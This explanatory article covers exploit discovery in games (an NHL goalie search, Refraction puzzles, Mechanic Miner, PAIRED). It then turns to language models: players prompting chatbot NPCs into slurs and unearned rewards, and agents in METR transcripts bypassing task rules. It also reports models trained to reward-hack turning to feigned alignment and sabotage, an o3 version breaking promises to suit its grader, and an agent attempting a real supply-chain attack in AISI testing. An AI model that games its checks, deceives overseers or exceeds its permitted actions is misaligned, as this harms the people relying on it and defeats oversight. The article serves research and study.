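The team trained the agent with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that encourages an agent to keep its actions varied while it learns. The algorithm also reuses old experience, which helps when the game runs slowly. Training stops when the agent scores on 90 percent of its attempts or hasn't improved for 50,000 steps.

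### Twenty runs, two strategies

The team first ran this set-up 20 times from different random starting points. Each run took between 16 minutes and about two and a half hours. Nine agents learned a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven learned a backhand from the right, all from similar positions.

More runs would have been a slow way to find other strategies. If an ordinary run has a 1 percent chance of ending in some third strategy, it takes about 69 runs to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. The algorithm worked as intended, since it was meant to find the best way to score and two ways were apparently better than the rest. Developers could fix those two and train again, but they would find only a couple of exploits per round. If they considered both shots fair, they would have nothing to fix, and the agents would keep finding the same two.

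The new method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), removes the reward for a strategy once an agent has found it:

1. Train a new agent until it stops improving.
2. Let the best version of it play until it has scored 100 goals, and record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Add that pair to a list of known strategies, unless the agent scores less than 10 percent of the time.
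4. Train another agent from scratch, but give it no reward for a goal scored within 2 metres of a listed position with the same type of shot. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the list contains one strategy, a backhand from 2 metres right of the net's centre and 4 metres in front of it. The next agent would be rewarded as follows:

| New goal | Distance from listed shot | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Backhand, 3 m right and 5 m out | 1.4 m | No |
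| Snapshot, 3 m right and 5 m out | 1.4 m | Yes |
| Backhand, 4 m right and 6 m out | 2.8 m | Yes |

The developers of *NHL 26* helped choose the 2-metre rule, and a tester who finds the results too similar can raise it to 4. Fuchs and colleagues contrast this with more general methods, one of which asks the user to set variety relative to the highest reward an agent could achieve. A tester can also put strategies on the list before training starts, such as goals the designers want players to score, or exploits the studio knows about but hasn't been able to fix.

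The list also stays the same while each agent trains. Some earlier methods trained several agents at once and rewarded each for differing from the others, so what counted as different changed as they learned, and training could become unstable. The drawback of training agents in sequence is that the time required grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies wanted.

### Six known exploits on an old build

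The team ran RAID twice on a single PC, for 30 rounds in 48 hours and for 10 rounds in 14 hours. Within ten rounds, each run had found both of the earlier strategies and eight more. The agents also differed in ways that the rule didn't require. In the longer run, agents 12 and 13 shot from almost the same spot but skated to it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

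All of the first ten agents in the longer run scored often enough to make the list, but only six of the next nine and three of the last eleven did, and the team stopped there. The team left low scorers off the list because they had probably got stuck on a poor version of some strategy, and a later agent might do better from the same position.

When the researchers showed their first results to the developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated build of the game in which those exploits still worked, so the team could compare its results with known exploits. The matches show that the method can find weaknesses that people care about, and that at least these six didn't depend on superhuman control.

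Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many other exploits the human testers had found, so the result doesn't establish how many the method misses. They also don't report any exploit that the agents found before the testers did. They keep the six strategies secret so that players can't use them. The method saves people's attention more than elapsed time, because the computer needed 14 hours or more but nobody had to watch it.

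The team ran this test on a development version of the game, so players never faced this goalie. The finished game came out on 12 September 2025 with more than 80 new save animations, according to Wccftech's *EA Sports NHL 26 Gameplay Deep-Dive Revealed* (2025). Any of the strategies may have stopped working by then.

### Goals without a shot

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting. The software at first recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals, and later agents could have kept earning the full reward for the same trick. The team changed the software to record the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot.

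The researchers' own test thus had a specification failure. They wanted each agent to do something new, but they had described a strategy by its shot, which is a natural way to think about hockey. A search can exclude only what its record describes, and an exploit is often something nobody thought to describe. Even the corrected record leaves out a lot. For example, if a goalie had two unrelated weaknesses that both led to a backhand from the same spot, finding one would remove the reward for finding the other.

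Averaging shot positions causes another problem. The eighth agent in the shorter run used a wrist shot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around their average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for the same shots. The researchers describe a worse hypothetical case, in which an agent scores half its goals from one spot and half from another 5 metres away. The average position is 2.5 metres from each spot, so the circle covers neither. The list would then contain a place from which the agent had never shot, and the next agent could learn the same behaviour. The researchers suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them.

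### Exploit or good play?

RAID produces a list of ways to score often, but a person still has to decide which of them are exploits, because the scoring rate doesn't distinguish exploits from skilled play. One forward might score 60 percent of the time by drawing the goalie to one side and shooting into the other, and another might score just as often by skating along a line that makes the goalie freeze. Designers would probably be happy with the first method, which rewards skill, and want to fix the second.

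*FIFA 99* gave a subtler example. In one sequence that Chan and colleagues evolved, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line, and the defender chasing it slows down because the ball seems to be going out. An attacker reaches it just in time and passes to a free teammate, who scores. The researchers thought this would be realistic and amusing once in a match, but it was unwanted because it worked repeatedly without the defender learning. Whether a goal is an exploit can therefore depend on whether the same play keeps working, which can't be seen from the goal alone.

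Software can identify some faults without a human reviewer. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) gave their system a written description of how a game should behave, and the system checked each test against it. This works for a rule such as "the player cannot pass through walls". To write a similar rule for the goalie, the studio would have to define which goals are fair, and Fuchs and colleagues argue that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. If the studio could write such a definition, it could presumably build much of it into the goalie.

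A comparison with other players can narrow the list. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days on a football simulation. They divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and searched each cell for starting positions where another team would have done better than TiZero. A goal counted as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If a weaker team scored in three of four attempts from some position and TiZero in one, the difference would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The grid kept the search from returning many versions of one mistake. The search found poor attacks near the opponent's goal, trouble with the offside rule and own goals.

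*NHL* developers could borrow the idea by trying each shot on an older version of the goalie. If the older goalie stops a shot that the new one lets in, the new one probably has a fault. If both let it in, the shot may be an exploit or just a very good shot, and somebody has to watch it to tell which.

Newer tools divide the work similarly. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) finds that ordinary language models can play unreleased games without a walkthrough and report bugs at an affordable cost. It sorts their reports into confirmed bugs, false alarms and a few inconclusive cases. It argues that the time saved lets people concentrate on "tastemaking" and improving the game. Whether a way of scoring feels unfairly easy is a matter of taste in this sense.

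### Has the exploit gone?

After changing the goalie, developers can run the search again to see whether the exploit reappears, but Fuchs and colleagues warn that its absence isn't enough to show that the change worked. Their two runs used the same unchanged goalie, but each found at least one strategy that the other missed. Chance affects which strategies an agent tries early on, and therefore which ones it settles on.

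Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit turns up in half of all runs while it still works, and that the developers think their repair has a 50 percent chance of having worked. One run without the exploit should raise their confidence only to 67 percent. Reaching 94 percent would take four such runs, or 56 hours if each takes 14 hours. This calculation assumes that the exploit, if it survived, is as easy to find as before. A partial repair might make it harder for an agent to find by chance but still allow a patient player to use it.

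Places on a map are easier to check than ways to deceive a goalie. When agents trained by Gordillo and colleagues climbed a corner to reach a platform, the team changed the slope, and the recorded route then used the elevator as intended. The software could record which places the agents had reached and how they were connected. Nobody has a list of all the ways to deceive a goalie, so nobody can say what share of them a search has covered.

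Testing the new goalie with the old agent doesn't work either. The agent's moves fit the old goalie so closely that a slight change in timing can make it miss, even if the new goalie has the same weakness. So a human tester at EA has to imitate the agent's strategy and adjust it to the new goalie.

EA's football team also keeps permanent tests. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes 344 of them for the goalkeeper in *EA SPORTS FC*. Each recreates a situation and checks whether the goalkeeper behaves as the designers expect. Testers add another whenever they find a new failure. According to EA (2026), the trained goalkeeper went into *FC 26* with more than 300 such tests.

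The goalkeeper's training shows why old tests have to stay. The researchers picked three situations in which it did badly and retrained it on one after another. Its success rates were:

| Situation | Before | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training situations | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failure 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failure 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
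| Failure 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each repair helped in the situation it targeted, and the average rose every time. But the first repair eliminated what little success the goalkeeper had in the second situation, and the third lowered the success rate there by 11 points. A team that tested each repair only in the situation it targeted would have missed both declines.

A fixed test has the opposite weakness to a new search, since it can detect the return of a known failure but not a variation on it. In the board game Go, for example, researchers found that a superhuman program called KataGo could lose to an attack that even novices can learn to defend against, built around a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the improved program never lost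 to the original attacker. But after they trained that attacker further against the improved program, it won 92 percent of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. The extra training took 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker beat it 81 percent of the time, again with a ring.

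Their method suggests a stricter test for a repaired goalie, in which the agent that found the exploit keeps training against the new version. If it soon scores from the same spot again, the repair has failed. If it doesn't, the developers have better evidence that the repair worked than a fresh search would give them, because this agent started close to the old exploit. This still isn't proof, since the agent may have narrowly missed a variation that works.

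## Refraction and other generators: levels that meet the rules and miss the point

Software can sometimes rule out every unwanted solution in a small puzzle, unlike in a hockey game. In *Quantifying over Play*, Smith, Butler and Popović (2013) did this for *Refraction*, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. They wanted software to design the puzzles, but a puzzle generator, like a character, can meet its specification and still fail to do what its designers intended.

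In *Refraction*, the player drags pieces onto a grid to guide laser beams from sources to targets. Each target needs a beam of a certain power, such as 2/12. Benders turn a beam, splitters divide it, combiners add beams, and blockers obstruct them. The designer may also include distractors, which are pieces the intended solution doesn't use.

Refraction needed a lot of puzzles. The team had already made at least eight full sequences of 20 to 50 levels each, and planned a sequel that would adapt to each player. An earlier tool could take a concept, such as splitting a beam, and produce a puzzle and a solution that used that concept. But players never saw that solution, and there was often an easier one.

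### Some solution and every solution

Experienced human designers made the same mistake. One of them, working with a learning scientist, wanted a level for practising 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. Learners often add the tops and bottoms of fractions separately, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12, so the designer added two 1/6 sources as a trap. The team noticed only much later that one of these sources alone solved the level, because 1/6 equals 2/12.

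Leaving out the layout, and supposing that the level also supplied two 1/12 beams, a player might try:

| Beams used | Power at the target | Solves the level? | Practises addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 and 1/12 | 2/12 | Yes | Yes |
| One 1/6 | 1/6 = 2/12 | Yes | No |
| 1/6 and 1/6 | 4/12 | No | Yes |
| 1/12 and 1/6 | 3/12 | No | Yes |

The top row shows that some solution uses addition. The designer needed every solution to use it, but the single 1/6 beam solves the level without addition.

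The trap created the shortcut, because adding the tops and bottoms of two equal fractions always gives back the same fraction. Any two equal beams that tempt a learner into this error will therefore also offer the shortcut. Unequal beams can avoid it. Suppose the target is 1/3, the level supplies two 1/6 beams, and the trap is a 1/2 beam and a 1/4 beam. The faulty method gives 2/6, which looks right, but without a splitter the only way to reach 1/3 is to add the two sixths.

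Smith and colleagues write the full requirement as a search for a puzzle p and an intended solution s such that, for every possible attempt t,

Solves(s, p) and [if Solves(t, p), then Concept(t, p)]

Concept(t, p) means that attempt t uses what puzzle p is meant to teach. The rule must require that the puzzle has a solution as well as that no solution avoids the concept. An impossible puzzle has no solutions, so it meets the second requirement automatically, and a generator given only that requirement could produce nothing but impossible puzzles.

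### Why the stronger rule is harder to compute

A single example can show that a puzzle has a solution or a shortcut, but showing that it has no shortcut requires accounting for every possible attempt. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to place ten different pieces on an empty 10-by-10 board, so the software has to rule out attempts in large groups instead of trying them one by one.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, makes the same distinction. Finding a solvable *Refraction* puzzle is in NP, the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, here a puzzle and its solution. Confirming that a given puzzle has no shortcut is in coNP, where a "no" answer can be checked quickly, here by looking at a shortcut. To design a shortcut-free puzzle, the software has to do both, proposing a puzzle and then confirming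 that it has no shortcut. Smith and colleagues show that the general problem is as hard as any in NP^NP, a class theorists believe to be larger than NP. This result describes the worst case, and particular puzzles can be much easier.

### How the team enforced it

Smith and colleagues explain their method with two imaginary people: Elise, who designs puzzles, and Fiona, who looks for shortcuts in them. If Elise handed over one puzzle after another, she could keep submitting variations with the same flaw, and if no puzzle could meet the request, she would have to go through every possible one before she could say so.

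The software therefore passes Fiona's findings back to Elise. Whenever the testing half finds a shortcut, the generating half gains a rule against puzzles that would fail for the same reason. The team used answer set programming, in which a designer describes a valid puzzle and a general-purpose solver searches for one. The description of *Refraction* took about 120 lines of code, and a designer could define a concept such as having at least six benders in use in a line or two.

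On a 2011 laptop, the software took this long to produce one puzzle for each of four requests:

| What every solution had to contain | Total time | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| A splitter and a combiner | 7.26 s | 2.12 s |
| At least two of each | 18.9 s | 8.29 s |
| One network joining all the pieces, across three pairs of sources and targets | 152 s | 140 s |
| A similar network, on a board without blockers | 74.2 s | 67.2 s |

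The times come from single puzzles, so they show only that the method was practical. The last request is the most impressive because a human designer might fill the board with blockers to leave few enough solutions to check by hand, but the software produced a level with no blockers.

The guarantee covers only the written version of the concept. If every solution must contain a combiner, every successful player will place one, but a player can do that by trial and error without adding any fractions. Smith and colleagues had seen a related problem, in which too many blockers give away the route and players who follow it may solve the mathematics by accident. They planned to add models of how players think, so that a puzzle could require a move that a particular player would not otherwise make. They timed the generator but didn't report whether anyone learned more from its puzzles.

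Other generators guarantee a minimum length for every solution, but that wouldn't protect *Refraction*, where a shortcut past the mathematics can use more pieces than the intended solution. Some games don't need such guarantees. The cave game *Spelunky* lays out a route from entrance to exit and then fills in the rooms, which may block the route, but the player can use ropes or bombs to get through. Taking an unplanned route is still a proper way to play *Spelunky*, whereas a player who avoids the fractions in *Refraction* misses the lesson.

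### Mechanic Miner and the jump inside the wall

Smith and colleagues treated unplanned solutions as faults, but Cook, Colton and colleagues set out to find them. Their paper *Mechanic Miner* (2013) presents software that searches a game's code for new mechanics, meaning things a player can do, such as jumping. Cook's doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Co-operative Coevolution for Computational Creativity* (2015), explains the process in detail.

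The software uses reflection, a programming technique that lets a running program inspect and change its own variables. It picks a variable, such as the strength of gravity, and an operation, such as reversing its sign, and assigns the change to a button. A simulated player then tries combinations of button presses on a level in which Santa Claus has to reach a present but can't jump high enough. This mechanic scores 1 if it gets Santa to the present, and otherwise scores the share of the level it opened up. The software combines and alters mechanics, favouring those with high scores, to produce new ones.

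This score is a proxy for a good mechanic, and Cook points out that it is biased towards mechanics that help the player move. A button that destroyed blocks might allow clever puzzles but score badly if it didn't take Santa much further.

To design levels for a mechanic, the software reverses the test. A level scores zero if the software can solve it with the ordinary moves alone, or can't solve it with the new mechanic. Any level that passes meets the stronger kind of rule, because every solution the software can find uses the mechanic. The software then compares each solution with targets for its length, its number of actions and how often it uses the mechanic. It also checks other solutions with the same number of actions, and gives the level the lowest score. If the target is four uses of the mechanic, a solution with four uses scores 1 on that measure, and a solution with one use scores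 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If the two are otherwise alike, the level gets the lower score.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for *Refraction*. The simulated player can change buttons only about two to eight times a second, and the software treats positions less than 4 pixels apart as the same. A person with faster fingers or better aim might find a route the software missed. Cook thought this very unlikely and came across no such case.

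The software's best-documented surprise involved a mechanic that Cook calls teleportation. One press moves Santa 70 pixels sideways, nearly nine tiles, and the next moves him back. The software designed levels for this mechanic with the present on top of a high cliff. The solutions it recorded made no sense to Cook, because teleportation moved Santa only sideways.

The cause was a flaw in the jumping code that Cook's team had written. The code let Santa jump whenever he was touching a floor. Teleporting could put him inside a solid wall, where the game counted the tile beneath him as floor. He could then jump repeatedly up through the wall until he came out at the top.

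The jump passes all three tests for an exploit. The software had an objective, its search selected the jump because it solved the level, and the account comes from someone who built the system. A tester at a studio would have reported the wall as a bug, but Cook presents the episode as a success because he wanted software that could surprise its makers. Which view is right depends on whether the designers wanted walls to stop the player or wanted to learn what else their code could do.

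### A mechanic that worked and was dull

Cook released *A Puzzling Present*, a game of 30 levels, in December 2012, and people have downloaded it more than 15,000 times. It left out teleportation and used three of the software's mechanics, which reversed gravity, doubled the height of Santa's jump, or made him bounce.

Mechanic Miner also discovered bouncing. Cook told Martin (2013) that it relied on an elasticity setting he hadn't known was in the game's code library. But players had to bounce in place until they were high enough to get anywhere. Cook called it "a bad mechanic" and explained that the software had "no concept of boredom". The test checked only whether Santa could reach the present, so bouncing passed despite the wait.

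*A Puzzling Present* was a researcher's demonstration rather than a studio product, but it is a first-hand case of a generator in a released game that met its rules and disappointed the person who wrote them. A penalty for waiting would have discouraged this mechanic, though nobody would have known to add one until someone had played it and identified what made it dull. In *Pixie*, Cook describes a later system that works in any Unity game engine project. Designers have more control over what this system looks for because they can mark up their code to narrow what it may change and what it should aim for.

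### PAIRED: a level-maker and two agents

Generators can also make levels for training AI agents rather than entertaining people. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) aimed to train agents to solve mazes they had never seen. Randomly placed obstacles rarely form anything like a maze. Rewarding a generator whenever the agent fails is worse, because the generator can wall off the goal.

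Their system, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The researchers want to train the first agent, the protagonist. The other, the antagonist, shares the generator's reward, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. With invented scores, the generator would earn:

| Level | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
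| Winding maze | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The generator gains nothing from impossible or trivial levels. It does best with levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet, so it has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

The gap between the agents' scores estimates regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the protagonist's score. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the antagonist's score stands in for it.

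Agents trained with PAIRED solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 percent of trials. Agents whose generator was rewarded when they failed solved it in 10 percent, and agents trained on random obstacles never solved it. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups never did.

Accounts of how PAIRED performed on simulated robots conflict. In the 2020 paper, Dennis and colleagues had the generator apply extra twisting forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot as it moved. They reported that PAIRED kept the task solvable, while a generator rewarded only for failure eventually made it impossible. But Dharna and colleagues reported that training with PAIRED failed on simulated robot control. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.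 Their account describes changes to a joint's resistance rather than added forces, so the two accounts may concern different experiments.

If the generator did favour the antagonist, its reward, the gap between the two agents' scores, explains why. The generator could give the antagonist easy conditions and the protagonist impossible ones. Their scores might then be 10 and 0, for a reward of 10, which is more than the winding maze earns. The protagonist would learn little from this, and the gap would no longer measure regret, which compares two scores under the same conditions.

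The researchers did not establish the full mechanism. Dharna and colleagues suggest the two agents may have begun to move differently, so the generator could infer from the robot's current state which agent was playing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states the generator could recognise. There is no direct evidence for either suggestion.

The generator had no such opportunity in the mazes, because it finished each one before either agent entered, and both agents faced the same walls. In the robot task, it could act while the agent was moving. One possible fix is to make the generator choose all its forces before either agent starts, and then apply the same sequence to both. The generator could still choose forces that suited the antagonist, but the protagonist would face them too.

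## General-purpose AI: do the studio lessons carry over?

Nearly every agent described so far worked in a single game, on an objective written for that game. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and can then attempt almost any task that people describe in words. Studios have begun to use these models as characters.

### Darth Vader and the hotfixes

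On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its shooter *Fortnite* as a character that players could talk to. He replied to the voice and text chat of nearby players, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* names Google's Gemini model and the voice company ElevenLabs as Epic's partners. The Walt Disney Company said the purpose was to let fans interact with Vader "in ways that wouldn't otherwise be possible".

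Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear the same day. According to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, he cursed back at a player who had cursed at him, in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, and appeared to use an anti-gay slur in another clip. Epic said it released a hotfix, a small urgent correction to a live game, within 30 minutes. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic on a separate hotfix for a reply that a player had drawn out with a prompt about "carcinogens".

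Players found this exploit, and nothing suggests that the model behind Vader was searching for a way to raise a score. The clips don't show whether it was a specification failure, because that depends on instructions that only Epic and its partners have seen. If the instructions amounted to "answer players as Vader would", a rude reply to a rude player satisfies them, and the specification lacked a constraint on language. If they already banned slurs, the specification was fine and the model failed to follow it.

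### Gifts for a sentence in brackets

Later that year, players did something similar for profit in *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game by Everstone Studio. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported around 190,000 concurrent players on Steam. Some of the game's NPCs are chatbots. Players can type whatever they like, the character reacts to their exact words, and a successful conversation makes them friends. Friends then send the player weekly gifts, according to Deltia's Gaming's *Where Winds Meet*.

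Some of these characters also require the player to do something for them first. Kicevski (2025), in *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards*, describes players getting around this by repeatedly echoing the character's own phrases, or by typing an action in brackets, as if narrating a scene, which the character accepts as done. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* likewise reports players collecting rewards for side quests they hadn't completed.

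Suppose a villager wants a letter taken to his sister. In an ordinary quest, the game checks a fact, such as whether the sister now has the letter. A chatbot that judges by the conversation has only text to check, and the player writes half of it. If the player claims in brackets that the letter has arrived, the claim looks much like a report of a real delivery. The conversation is a proxy for the errand, and the player, who benefits if the errand counts as done, partly controls it. The hallucinating agent in *NetHack* passed its test in a similar way, by changing what the check looked at.

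One repair would be to let the language model handle the dialogue and have the game release the gift only when its own records show that the letter arrived. This works for letters but wouldn't work for a villager who wants consoling after a death, because the game doesn't record whether a villager has been consoled. Conversations like that are presumably why a studio would want a chatbot.

The rest of the game's design limits the damage. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* notes that the chatbots don't replace the major characters or affect the story. Two of them may attack a player whose answers they take as a threat or an insult, but Space4Games' *How to win over the AI* says they come back after being killed and behave as if nothing had happened. A player can also wipe a conversation and start again.

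### Agents that cheat at their work

Outside games, language models increasingly work as agents that write and run code for hours, and the models themselves find the exploits. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, published MALT (METR, 2025), a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models work on 403 software and research tasks. It contains 103 cases in which a model bypassed or ignored the constraints of its task although nobody had prompted it to misbehave.

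One agent had to make a training script run faster. The script still had to train a model, but the agent linked to the existing reference model and presented that as the result. Another agent was told not to train on hand-written answers, but it wrote some example answers, including one about the capital of France, and used those.

Dividing 103 by 10,919 doesn't give a cheating rate, because METR found the cases partly by looking for suspicious scores and for words such as "hack" and "cheating". METR warns that the frequencies in the collection don't measure how common the behaviour is. A broader test suggests that the behaviour isn't confined to a few models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, where they could exploit the specification. It reports that all of the models did so, Grok 4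 most often.

The boat in *CoastRunners* satisfied its only specification, its points. The agent with the hand-written answers had instructions in plain English as well as whatever would score its work, and it broke the instructions to do well on the scoring. By the definition used for games, this isn't a specification failure, because the instructions stated the rule. It is still reward hacking in the broad sense, since the agent pursued a good result by a method it had been told not to use.

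METR also read the models' chain of thought, which is what they write to themselves while they work. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models know such cheating is not what users want "and cheat anyway".

### When cheating spreads

When an agent learns an exploit in a game, the exploit usually affects only its behaviour in that game. But researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that when a language model learns an exploit, the effects may spread to its behaviour in other situations.

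In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained only to predict text. They taught it ways to hack rewards, through prompts or invented documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to hack the tasks, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

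Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, the experiment shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but provides less evidence about how often a model would start on its own. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts only partly fixed the misbehaviour. The model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. This narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what they reward, so the model no longer disobeys its instructions when it cheats. The remedy has no equivalent for the boat, which was never given instructions.

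### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the scoring is good. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

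The team started with choices that hardly matter, such as whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum posts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded loops and users preferred comprehensions. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is favoring what the grader rewards over what users prefer.

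Both parties have to appear in the documents. When early experiments included only one, a model that learned what one authority liked tended to assume the others agreed, so a shift towards comprehensions could have been an attempt to please users.

Before relying on the method, the team tested it on three models it had deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The results pointed to the right party in nearly every test, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test environments. The team attributes this more to that model's training than to the method, since the original model already favoured the grader.

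They then examined four saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader had more influence on the later versions than on the early ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

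The most telling experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who insist on honesty, while the other copy's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who insist on finishing the task.

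| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages can hide a strong effect when a behaviour is already nearly universal or nearly absent, so for coding style the team compared log-odds. For two rates p and q, the gap is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

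By that measure the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so 87 percent was close to its normal rate. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This is mildly encouraging, since the model can evidently keep a promise. But whether it does so seems to depend on what it believes about the grader, and it would presumably stop if it lost that belief. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

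Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results may not generalise. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they aren't the model that people used. On 4 December 2026, a participant in an AI safety course reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

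### Why varied training might make it worse

When an agent exploits one environment, a natural response is to train it on many. OpenAI suggested something like this after *CoastRunners*. Recent theoretical work is a reason to be cautious about this approach.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and others from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start.

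In a simplified example with invented numbers, training has 100 steps, and a habit's weight grows by 10% at each step where it earns reward. A trick that works in only one task starts with 100 times the weight of a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

With a single task, both habits earn reward at all 100 steps and grow by the same factor, so the trick keeps its hundredfold lead. If the same 100 steps are spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, then each trick earns reward at only ten steps and grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The general habit still earns reward at every step and grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. It finishes with about 53 times the weight of any one trick. The example assumes that the general habit works equally well on every task, which favors it.

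A trait can also spread without helping at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of traits in reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The core of that equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative success

If boastful answers happen to be correct more often, rewarding correctness will make the model more boastful, even though nobody rewarded boasting. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

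In this respect, a game is a poor guide to a general-purpose model. The boat had one course and one source of points, so a concept of "whatever the scorer rewards" would have earned it no more points than turning left. For a model trained on thousands of differently scored tasks, that concept may be useful in nearly all of them.

### Saying that an act is harmful, and doing it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a serious case in July 2026. AISI tests whether people could misuse models for cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* explains that the test conditions are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

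According to the technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Some of this action was against real people and organisations. In the worst instance, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

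It was unclear at first how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people. In October AISI published an analysis based partly on replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet the model often said such an attack would be harmful when AISI asked about it separately.

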